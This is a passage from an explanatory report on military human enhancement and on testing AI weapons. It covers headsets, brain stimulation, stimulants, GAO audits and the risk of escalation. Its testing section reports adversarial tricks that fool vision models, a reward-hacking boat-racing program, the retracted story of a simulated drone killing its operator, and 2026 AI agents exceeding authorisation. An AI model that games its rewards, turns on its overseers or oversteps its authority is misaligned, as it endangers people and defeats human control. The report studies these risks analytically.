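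GAO and the Army disagree about whether version 1.2, which had a new shape and better sensors, was enough of an improvement. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that low-light vision and reliability had improved sufficiently in more than 400 prototypes, but that the Army could not afford to produce them at scale. GAO concluded that version 1.2 did not adequately fix the poor performance in low light or the weight on soldiers' helmets. Two infantry squads tried it in August 2024, but DOT&E did not count this as an operational test. A proper assessment planned for April 2025 might have settled the question. DOT&E later reported that the Army cancelled the assessment that month, when it approved transferring Microsoft's contract to Anduril.

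Militarnyi's *US Army Writes Off $1.8 Billion in IVAS Headsets Due to Defects* reports that an official from the inspector general's office blamed rushed and overly ambitious requirements, which pushed developers towards unproven technology. That explains why the early headsets were poor, but not why the Army bought thousands of them.

The successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), has several competing designs. Anduril won a $159 million award in September 2025, according to Army Times (2026). Elbit America received a further $120.5 million, according to Taylor (2026), in *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*. The start-up Rivet is making smart glasses instead of a full headset, and says it has delivered 70 prototypes. Its chief executive wants soldiers to command an AI agent that would command robots and drones, according to Terrill (2026), in *Startup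 wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*.

Anduril has built hundreds of headsets for the first phase, and the 75th Ranger Regiment has tested some of its equipment. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that tests of an upgraded model should begin in early 2027 and that the Army may narrow the competition in 2028. The Army plans a modular design, which would let it replace a poor sensor without scrapping the whole headset.

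No public test results yet show that soldiers fight better with any of these designs, so the benefit is still only a claim. RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude* reports that former soldiers and analysts at the research organisation RAND worry that radio messages and graphics will distract soldiers from their surroundings. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants the Government Accountability Office to examine the SBMC programme.

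### Brain interfaces and electrical stimulation

The clearest successes with brain-computer interfaces have been medical. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, Collinger, Wodlinger and colleagues placed two grids of electrodes in a paralysed woman's brain, and she learned to move a robotic arm by thinking about the movement (*High-performance neuroprosthetic control by an individual with tetraplegia*, 2013). Even a slow and imperfect arm restored an ability she had lost. A healthy soldier can already use an ordinary controller by hand, so an implant would have to outperform it by enough to justify brain surgery.

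DARPA tried to remove the need for surgery. In 2019 it chose six teams for its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme, which aimed to let able-bodied service members control drones or defend computer networks. Each team's device had to read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, with a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. This is very hard from outside the head because the skull blurs electrical signals. The teams therefore explored light, ultrasound and magnetic fields, in some cases with tiny particles that would reach the brain without an operation.

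*Subsecond multichannel magnetic control of select neural circuits in freely moving flies* (Sebesta et al., 2022) describes related work at Rice University on fruit flies genetically modified so that heat activated particular nerve cells. When the researchers used a magnetic field to heat nanoparticles in the flies' brains, the flies spread their wings in less than a second. This demonstrates a way of sending a signal into a brain, which is far less than a two-way link through a human skull. No public evidence shows that N3 has given soldiers a working device.

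DARPA has also funded work on memory. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) describes a test on 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Software predicted when a patient was likely to forget a word and delivered a pulse at that moment, which improved recall by about 15%. In 2023, an overlapping team reported a 19% improvement in eight people with traumatic brain injuries. These results are encouraging for injured veterans, but they don't show that the method would help people with normal memory, and nobody could ethically implant electrodes in thousands of healthy soldiers to find out.

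Other researchers have tried stimulating healthy people's brains from outside the body with transcranial direct current stimulation, which sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. For *A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine on vigilance and cognitive performance during extended wakefulness*, McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2014) kept 30 service members awake for 30 hours. One group received stimulation, another caffeine and a third neither. The stimulated group stayed more attentive than the others. But each group had only about ten people, and people differ so much in how they cope with lost sleep that two or three unusually resilient volunteers could affect the result.

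The wider evidence is mixed. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015), in *Quantitative review finds no evidence of cognitive effects in healthy populations from single-session transcranial direct current stimulation*, combined earlier experiments and found no reliable benefit. Other researchers criticised how they selected and pooled the results. Air Force researchers have since studied 40 service members during 34 hours without sleep and reported better performance after stimulation of the vagus nerve in the neck. An independent group needs to repeat that study, preferably with a convincing sham treatment, because volunteers who can feel a current may guess which group they are in. Stimulation as a military enhancement rates as demonstrated, but it is not yet reliable enough for a commander to depend on.

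### Stimulants for people who cannot sleep

Stimulants work better, though mostly by restoring performance lost to tiredness. Caldwell and colleagues tested dextroamphetamine on six Army helicopter pilots in 1995. The pilots stayed awake for about 40 hours and flew a simulator more accurately after repeated 10 mg doses than after a placebo. There is similar evidence for modafinil, which doctors prescribe for disorders that cause excessive sleepiness. In *Modafinil's Effects on Simulator Performance and Mood in Pilots During 37 h Without Sleep* (2004), Caldwell and colleagues tested ten Air Force pilots. Their accuracy fell by about 27% from its rested level with modafinil and by more than 80% without it.

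A fall of 27% is still large, so the drug only reduced the damage. Ten pilots are too few to reveal rare side effects. The people in these trials were badly short of sleep, so the results cannot show that modafinil would improve a rested pilot's performance.

Caffeine may maintain alertness during sleep loss about as well as the drug modafinil. Wesensten and colleagues (2002), in *Maintaining alertness and performance during sleep deprivation*, gave sleep-deprived volunteers modafinil, caffeine or a placebo at a US Army research institute. The higher doses of modafinil helped, but no more than 600 mg of caffeine did, which is about the amount in several strong cups of coffee. Modafinil may still suit long missions better because its effect lasts longer.

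People on stimulants may also misjudge how well they are doing. Baranski and Pigeau (1997), in *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep deprivation*, studied 41 people in a 64-hour Canadian military experiment. Those who took modafinil became overconfident about their performance, especially in the first few hours after a dose, but those who took amphetamine did not. A soldier deciding whether to fire may need an accurate sense of their own tiredness as much as quick reactions.

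The US Air Force has long allowed some aircrew to take dextroamphetamine, and in 2003 it approved modafinil for certain bomber crews. The risks drew public attention after an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian troops near Kandahar in April 2002, killing four. Both pilots on the mission had taken dextroamphetamine, and their lawyers argued that the drug had impaired their judgement. The Air Force rejected that explanation. The incident alone cannot show whether the drug was a factor, because the pilots were also flying a long mission at night and believed they were under fire.

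### Claims about genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers

John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2020 that China had conducted tests on members of its armed forces in the hope of giving them biologically enhanced capabilities, which China denied. Ratcliffe did not describe the tests, and "biologically enhanced" could cover a drug or a hormone as well as an altered gene. The claim deserves attention because he had access to secret intelligence, but without published evidence it remains unverified.

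In 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a team linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences had put a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny and very hardy animal, into human embryonic stem cells. Nearly 90% of the modified cells reportedly survived a dose of X-rays that would normally kill them. The team suggested that the method might one day help soldiers survive radiation after a nuclear attack.

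Cells in a dish are much easier to alter than a person. To protect an adult soldier, doctors would have to deliver the gene to enough cells in the bone marrow, gut and other vulnerable organs without causing cancer or an immune reaction. The gene may not help every type of cell. In a 2023 study, *The Tardigrade damage suppressor protein Dsup promotes DNA damage in neurons*, Escarcega and colleagues found that the gene's protein harmed nerve cells.

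Editing an embryo would alter every cell of the resulting person, but that person would take about 18 years to reach military age. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Although his work shows that edited embryos can be brought to birth, it does not show that anyone can reliably produce a stronger or braver adult, especially since such traits depend on many genes and on how a person grows up. There is no good public evidence that a genetically enhanced soldier exists.

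### What planners expected

*Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a 2019 US Army study, picked out four enhancements that its contributors thought would be technically feasible by 2050. These enhancements can be compared with the nearest public results so far.

| Expected enhancement | Nearest public result |
|---|---|
| Better eyesight and awareness through changes to the eye | External headsets; soldiers did better without IVAS in 2022 |
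| Better hearing and communication through changes to the ear | External headsets, and implants for people with hearing loss |
| Muscle control through a suit of sensors and light-sensitive nerves | No known trial in soldiers; ankle exoskeletons save around 10% of energy |
| A two-way link between the brain and machines | Implants in patients, and nonsurgical experiments in flies |

The forecast's deadline is still 24 years away, so these results do not disprove it. The study predicted that civilian medicine would drive much of the progress, and so far that looks right, since the most impressive brain interfaces have been for paralysed people. There is little evidence yet for its more dramatic prediction, that healthy soldiers would want the same technology.

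*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), by the British defence ministry and the German armed forces' planning office, treats the human body as a "platform" that a military can improve, as it would a ship or an aircraft. It separates optimisation, which helps people reach their natural potential, from enhancement, which takes them beyond it. By that distinction, most of what works today is optimisation. For example, modafinil helps a tired pilot fly closer to their rested standard, as better sleep would.

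### Consent, safety and life after service

A soldier can find it hard to refuse an enhancement even if it is officially voluntary. The US Air Force asked pilots to sign a consent form before taking dextroamphetamine. The Air Force warned them on the form that if they declined the drug when its use seemed appropriate, a commander could decide that they were unfit to fly the mission. This is sensible because an exhausted pilot is dangerous, but a pilot who expects to lose a mission, and perhaps a promotion, by refusing is not choosing as freely as a patient does.

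Before the 1991 Gulf War, US regulators allowed the Pentagon to give troops pyridostigmine bromide without their informed consent, as protection against a nerve agent. About 250,000 took it. Many veterans later suffered chronic pain, fatigue and memory problems. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that the pills were one cause, but Institute of Medicine panels had earlier found the evidence insufficient. Poor records of who took what, and when, made the question harder to answer. Although the pills were meant to protect troops rather than enhance them, the case shows that a military introducing any new drug or device would need health records from before the first use, a log of each exposure, and medical checks that continue after the person leaves.

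Some enhancements are much easier to reverse than others. A soldier can take off a headset, and most of a modafinil dose wears off within a day or two. Removing a brain implant requires another operation, and doctors currently have no reliable way to undo a genetic change throughout the body. An implant may also stop being useful while it is still in place. Around 2020 the US company Second Sight ended support for its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 people with devices that might be impossible to repair. A military that puts implants in soldiers would therefore need to fund maintenance and removal for decades, even if the manufacturer goes out of business.

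Worn and implanted devices also produce sensitive data. Atherton (2018), in *Soldiers will inevitably put devices in their bodies. Then what?*, argued that the Pentagon would need a large cybersecurity effort to protect them. In 2018 a public map from the fitness company Strava revealed the outlines of military bases because soldiers had recorded their runs with ordinary wearables. An enemy who broke into a headset network might learn where a unit was or show it false information. The Pentagon's testers put the cyber weaknesses of the IVAS headset in a classified annex. Commanders could also misuse the data, for example by basing promotions on records of soldiers' stress or attention. Rules would have to settle who may see such data, how long the military may keep it, and whether veterans can take a copy or have it deleted.

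France has published one of the most specific official positions on soldier enhancement. In a December 2020 opinion, the defence ministry's ethics committee accepted research on enhanced soldiers so that France would not fall behind. It opposed enhancements that would weaken a soldier's free will in combat or control over the use of force, make it harder to return to civilian life, or involve genetic or eugenic practices. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, replied that France would say yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation. She also warned that not everyone shared France's scruples and that France had to prepare for such a future.

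Her warning points to a weakness in the French position. A government that fears falling behind may abandon its limits once a rival appears to have crossed them. Ratcliffe's claim about China, published the same week, shows how little evidence might create that fear. The British-German study accepts this possibility more openly, suggesting that national interest, rather than an explicit ethical argument, may decide the matter.

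The free-will test is also hard to apply. An implant that suppressed fear would probably fail it. Modafinil made some tired people overconfident, but exhaustion also impairs judgement, so banning every drug that affects a soldier's decisions could leave the soldier less able to decide. A more practical test would compare the soldier's judgement with and without the enhancement in the same conditions, including whether they still recognise when not to shoot. The trials of stimulants, headsets and stimulation described above mostly measured alertness, accuracy and speed.

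## How are these systems tested, and why do they fail?

Before a military puts a weapon into service, it runs trials to check that it works and is safe to use, a process called test and evaluation. For an ordinary missile, engineers test the parts, simulate thousands of flights and then fire a few real missiles to check the simulation. A few firings can be enough because the physics of missile flight is well understood. If a missile flies properly at -10°C and at 30°C, it will almost certainly do so at 10°C.

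Software that has learned from examples offers much less assurance of this kind. A vision model may recognise a tank on sand and on snow but miss it on wet grass. Its developers may not be able to predict which scenes will cause such mistakes.

### More conditions than anyone can try

Testing a target-finding drone in every combination of six kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, four times of day, eight types of vehicle, eight viewing angles and three levels of jamming would take 23,040 flights, or 63 years at one flight a day. Even that would leave out smoke, camouflage, battle damage and nearby civilians. Testers therefore use recorded images and simulations for most combinations, and save live flights for those that matter most or look most likely to cause trouble. But a drone that copes with simulated fog may still fail in real fog.

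The software also changes after officials approve it. A missile can stay unchanged in storage for years, but a drone's developers may retrain its vision model every few weeks to deal with new camouflage. Retraining can make a model better at spotting trucks in snow and worse at something it used to get right. Testers check for this with regression testing, which means repeating a fixed set of old cases after each change, but they catch only the mistakes that those cases reveal.

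For the same reason, testing has to continue after a military fields the system. In 2023 GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that an AI system in use "needs to be continuously monitored" in case new data makes it worse. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes the warning.

Enemies also change the conditions on purpose. Once Russian crews learn which frequencies a Ukrainian drone uses or which shapes its software looks for, they can change their jammers or cover their vehicles. Good trials include a "red team", people who play the enemy and are free to try anything, because a scripted trial only tests the drone against the tactics in the script.

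In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully reflect four practices of successful companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, keeping a detailed digital model of the product, and continually asking users for feedback. According to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, the Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which was to have test plans set out how users would give continuing feedback. This rejection is unfortunate for learning systems, because crews are likely to be the first to notice when the software starts to struggle with something new.

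### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a drone goes through 300 independent trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The result rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a rate just below 1% remains possible. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

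| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But if an army used the drone 10,000 times, about 100 wrong attacks would still be consistent with the drone's test results. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft twice in about 41,000 flights. To show that a defence makes this mistake no more often, testers would need some 61,000 flights without a mistake.

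The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to arrange. If a team makes 30 flights a day for ten days over the same field, with the same truck and the same light each day, all of a day's flights may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 flights provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises to 26%.

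The limit also does not carry over to other conditions. If 270 of the 300 flights took place in clear weather and 30 in fog, the failure rate in fog could be as high as 9.5%, and 10,000 more flights in clear weather would not reduce that figure.

If every trial includes a tank, a drone can score 300 out of 300 by attacking whatever vehicle it sees. Testers also need trials with only a tractor, an ambulance or an empty field, where the right result is no attack.

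### Scenes the software has not learned

Target recognition can fail badly when the view changes, as a US Air Force experiment showed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (Tucker, 2021) reports an account of the experiment by Major General Daniel Simpson. The developers first gave a target-recognition system data from a sensor viewing a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly overhead. The software was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, which did not cover the second view. The false confidence is perhaps more worrying than the errors, because an operator would have seen no sign that the software was failing.

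In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li, Gong and colleagues (2019) studied the same weakness more systematically. They turned and moved 3D models of 30 familiar objects in simulation and showed the pictures to a widely used image-recognition network. The network recognised the objects in their usual positions but got about 97% of all possible positions wrong. It labelled a school bus as a punching bag in one position and a snowplough in another. Nearly all of the misidentified pictures also fooled two other networks, so checking with a second model of the same kind would have helped very little.

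The 97% figure exaggerates the risk in ordinary use, since it includes positions a bus will never be in. The networks are also old, and developers can add unusual views to the training images. But overturned, burnt and half-buried vehicles are more common on a battlefield than in most training images, and drones film them from above.

Ordinary software can also fail in conditions that its designers did not expect. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a tiny timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran. After more than 100 hours, the system was searching for the missile in the wrong place. Army officials had assumed that nobody would run it for so long without a restart. Engineers were able to find the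 error in the code and correct it, and the new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. When a vision model fails, there is no single faulty line to correct, so its developers have to retrain and retest it.

### Deception, lost links and crowds of machines

A decoy such as an inflatable tank may fool both a pilot and a computer, but some tricks that would not fool a person work on software. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. A driver would still have read the sign correctly, but an image classifier got it wrong in about 85% of the frames filmed from a moving car. They designed the stickers with full knowledge of how that classifier worked, and an enemy may not have that knowledge.

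Much simpler tricks can also fool these systems. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect Marines walking around. They then asked eight Marines to approach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the robot detected none of the eight. It had learned what people look like when they walk, so it missed Marines who looked different. The story comes from one official and has no published report behind it, but it illustrates why a red team should be free to improvise.

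A weapon needs instructions for what to do if it loses its radio link. It can return to its launch point, circle, land, destroy itself or continue its mission, and each choice is dangerous in some situations. A drone that returns may lead the enemy to its crew, and one that continues may attack after its commander has tried to call it off.

The pre-programmed procedure that an uncrewed system follows when it loses its control link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland and flew about 37 km, entering restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy said a software fault had prevented it from following the procedure. Operators later regained control and landed it safely. Testers can look for such faults by cutting the link at every stage of a mission, including the last seconds before an attack.

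Groups of machines can fail even when each machine works. If ten drones lose contact with one another and each picks one of ten targets at random, an average of 3.5 targets will get no drone, while others get two or three. Each drone works as designed, so testing a single drone would not reveal the problem.

Machines that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 100 drones had an independent 1% chance of mistaking a bus for a military truck, about one of them would do so. But drones that run the same model and see the same bus from similar angles may all get it right or nearly all get it wrong. Commanders who assume that the drones' errors are independent will underestimate the chance that many drones make the same mistake at once.

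Updates are also a risk because they may reach some machines and not others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described a civilian example in 2013, when it charged the trading firm Knight Capital. The firm had put new code on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began sending millions of orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A drone unit near the front, with poor communications, could easily end up with a similar mismatch. Testers should therefore try groups of machines running mixed versions as well as the latest one.

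### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Testing the software alone leaves out the person who is supposed to check its output. If a system gets five out of every 100 targets wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets one through, while a reviewer who catches 20% lets four through.

In a classic flight-simulator experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to watch gauges and respond to events. Half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time, even though they had been told that the gauges were always correct.

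Soldiers are trained and have more at stake than students in a simulator, so they may check more carefully. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested more than 100 Dutch police officers on a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to direct police work. The researchers varied whether the recommendation agreed with the officer's own judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the software mainly when it agreed with them, and explanations made no measurable difference.

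This result is more encouraging than the one with students, since the officers did not obey the software blindly. But it also means that people may fail to catch errors that they and the software both make. An intelligence officer who already suspects that a building is a weapons store has little reason to look again if the software also labels it as one. If both rely on the same outdated record, as in Minab, the software's label is no further evidence that the officer is right.

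People may defer more when they are unsure and have little time. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 558 civilians a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images of people, judged whether they were enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their decisions became considerably worse. No one's life was at stake, and participants may have assumed that the researchers would not give them a useless robot. Soldiers are likely to assume the same of equipment their army issues.

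A little training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a one-hour introduction to AI could make them more trusting of it. It would be better to have them practise with software that makes realistic mistakes and measure how many they catch.

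### The drone that did not kill its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. He said that the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade strikes, and that when its trainers penalised it for the killing, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used. The Royal Aeronautical Society summarised his remarks in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and newspapers around the world reported the story as a real test.

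The Air Force denied running any simulation in which a drone turned on its operator. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

Hamilton also said the outcome was plausible, and software does sometimes earn points in ways its designers did not want. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it went round in circles hitting the same targets, which earned more points. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

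This could happen with a weapon only if its software learned by trial and error from a score and was free to take actions its designers had not considered. Terminal guidance does not learn from a score and can only steer. A more capable system that plans whole missions would come closer to meeting these conditions, so its testers would need to search for forbidden shortcuts as well as measure how often it succeeds.

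In 2026 several commercial AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, some of them during tests. These incidents are good evidence that software with a broad goal and many tools can take steps that nobody foresaw, which is directly relevant to the Pentagon's plans to use agents in battle management. An attack drone with a narrow vision model is more likely to hit a tractor because it looks like a tank, and the incidents are not evidence that it would act as the agents did.

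### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of "responsible AI" at the Pentagon. Responsible AI is the department's approach to making its AI safe and trustworthy and to speeding up adoption, on the theory that troops will use what they trust. According to the audit, a May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks. The tenets cover oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things, but they are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the memorandum is something the department "has signaled that should be implemented".

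GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries the NPR report, gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
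- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first result is less alarming than it sounds, because a team that has identified a risk has at least looked for one and may be able to reduce it. The four teams that had identified none may have safer projects or may not have looked very hard.

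The second result is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* words it differently, reporting that in four cases no requirements matched the tenets. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the requirements could either conflict with the tenets or not mention them. Either way, a contractor has little reason to build something the requirements leave out.

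The uncertainty about monitoring is the most serious of the three because a model can get worse as conditions change, and if nobody is watching its output, the first sign of trouble may be a wrong attack. The other seven officials said that monitoring would take place, but that doesn't guarantee it will.

Ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO cautioned against generalising from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it does not cover the effect of Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which prioritised speed. In a speech that month, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

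According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, the Marine Corps said it could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Without this information, testers can still measure how often a model is wrong, but they will struggle to work out why or predict where it will fail next.

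The office that should help with these problems had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration would have eased difficulties they had in that period.

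The Pentagon replied by email that it agreed with GAO's two recommendations to give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. The same office had already told GAO, however, that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured. The recommendations also deal with how the department organises its work, so the Pentagon could carry out both and still have projects that nobody monitors.

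### Fewer independent testers

Each service runs its own trials. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that reported on the IVAS headset, oversees the most important ones and reports to Congress. Its independence matters because a service that has spent years on a weapon usually wants it to pass.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractors' support within seven days. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), he said the office performed redundant functions beyond its legal duties and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

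Accounts of the cut to DOT&E's staff range from about half to three-quarters, mainly because they start from different totals. DOT&E had 94 staff, so a reduction to 46 was a cut of 51%. The 30 civilians it was left with were 76% fewer than the 126 it was authorised to have. The number of civilian posts later rose to 45.

A further GAO report, published in June 2026, examined the consequences. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in one year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the fall came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. But DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and early fielding, where many new technologies start. Its remaining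 staff were also responsible for more programmes each, often outside their own fields. They told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which matters because jamming is the main reason for giving drones more autonomy.

GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a weapon that had actually done so.

Hegseth has a serious argument for accepting this. He said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", since troops waiting for a better weapon are in danger too. GAO agrees that testing problems have contributed to delays. But cutting tests would not have made immature technology ready any sooner, and GAO's annual weapons assessment of July 2026 found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the faster route between 2018 and 2025 began with such technology.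 It also found that nine programmes with several immature technologies had made limited progress on them.

Outsiders now find it harder to judge the results for themselves. By August 2026 DOT&E had restricted its annual reports, including old ones, to readers with a Defense Department identity card. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official explained that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the reports help ensure the military fixes dangerous defects, and the law requires the office to publish them.

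The official's worry is reasonable, because AI makes it easier to piece together scattered facts. The office could have addressed much of that worry by moving sensitive details to a classified annex, as it did in its report on the IVAS headset. The public part of that report gave soldiers' families and taxpayers their best evidence of how the headset performed.

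## Could automation start or escalate a war?

Historians know of no war that began because a machine opened fire by itself. A more realistic worry is that an accident or a limited clash could escalate into a much larger conflict. Automation could contribute if people act on a false alarm before checking it, if two automated forces react to each other, or if leaders take more risks because none of their own soldiers can die.

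### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, ground radars had detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the false alarm.

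Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have noticed the error if he had reported an attack. But they would have had little time, because a land-based American missile needed only about half an hour to arrive.

The Petrov case is good evidence for keeping people involved in nuclear warning, though it does not prove that a person will always do better than software. Petrov used his knowledge of American strategy, which the satellites could not provide. But a program that waited for ground radar to confirm the launch would also have withheld the alarm, and an officer who followed procedure might have passed it on.

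Real targets are far rarer in nuclear warning than they were for Patriot in Iraq. If a system never misses an attack but raises one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, only about one alarm in 1,001 is real. An alarm deserves more weight during a crisis, but that is also when people are least inclined to dismiss it.

False alarms in air defence have killed many people without starting wars. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Governments then had days to work out what had happened, as they did after the Vincennes disaster. They would not have that time if the response to a false alarm were a nuclear launch.

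Automation could also reduce the pressure to launch quickly. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a crew in a bunker decides whether to launch, but only after someone has switched the system on, its sensors have detected nuclear explosions, and it has lost contact with the high command. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to act on a doubtful warning, but a fault in it could be catastrophic.

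### Machines reacting to machines

There is no confirmed case of two automated forces drawing each other into a battle that neither side wanted. The best-known comparison is the US stock market fall of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push share prices down sharply within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and then prices began to recover. Two armies at war have no shared safeguard that could pause both sides in this way.

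Small errors can make such a loop dangerous even if both sides want calm. Suppose each side's software answers an attack with 90% of the force its sensors measure, which should make the exchange die down. If the sensors on both sides overestimate that force by 25%, each reply will be 12.5% stronger than the attack it answers. If each reply takes 30 seconds, the tenth will come after five minutes and be more than three times as strong as the first attack.

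In a wargame RAND published in 2020, players represented countries with many autonomous weapons, and the speed of those weapons led to unintended escalation. This makes the danger plausible, but one game with imagined weapons cannot show how likely it is.

The risk of escalation depends largely on what the software is allowed to attack. Software that fires at a missile's launcher gives the other side a new attack to answer, while a ship's gun that only shoots down the missile does not. Commanders could therefore let machines intercept incoming weapons, where seconds matter, and require a person to approve any strike in return.

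### When the enemy shoots down a drone

After Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes but then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. When a Russian fighter collided with a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States protested but continued its drone flights. But when a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

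These responses suggest that leaders care much more about dead soldiers than lost machines. A wargame study by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg supports this. National security professionals facing similar crises responded with more restraint when the aircraft involved was a drone than when it had a crew.

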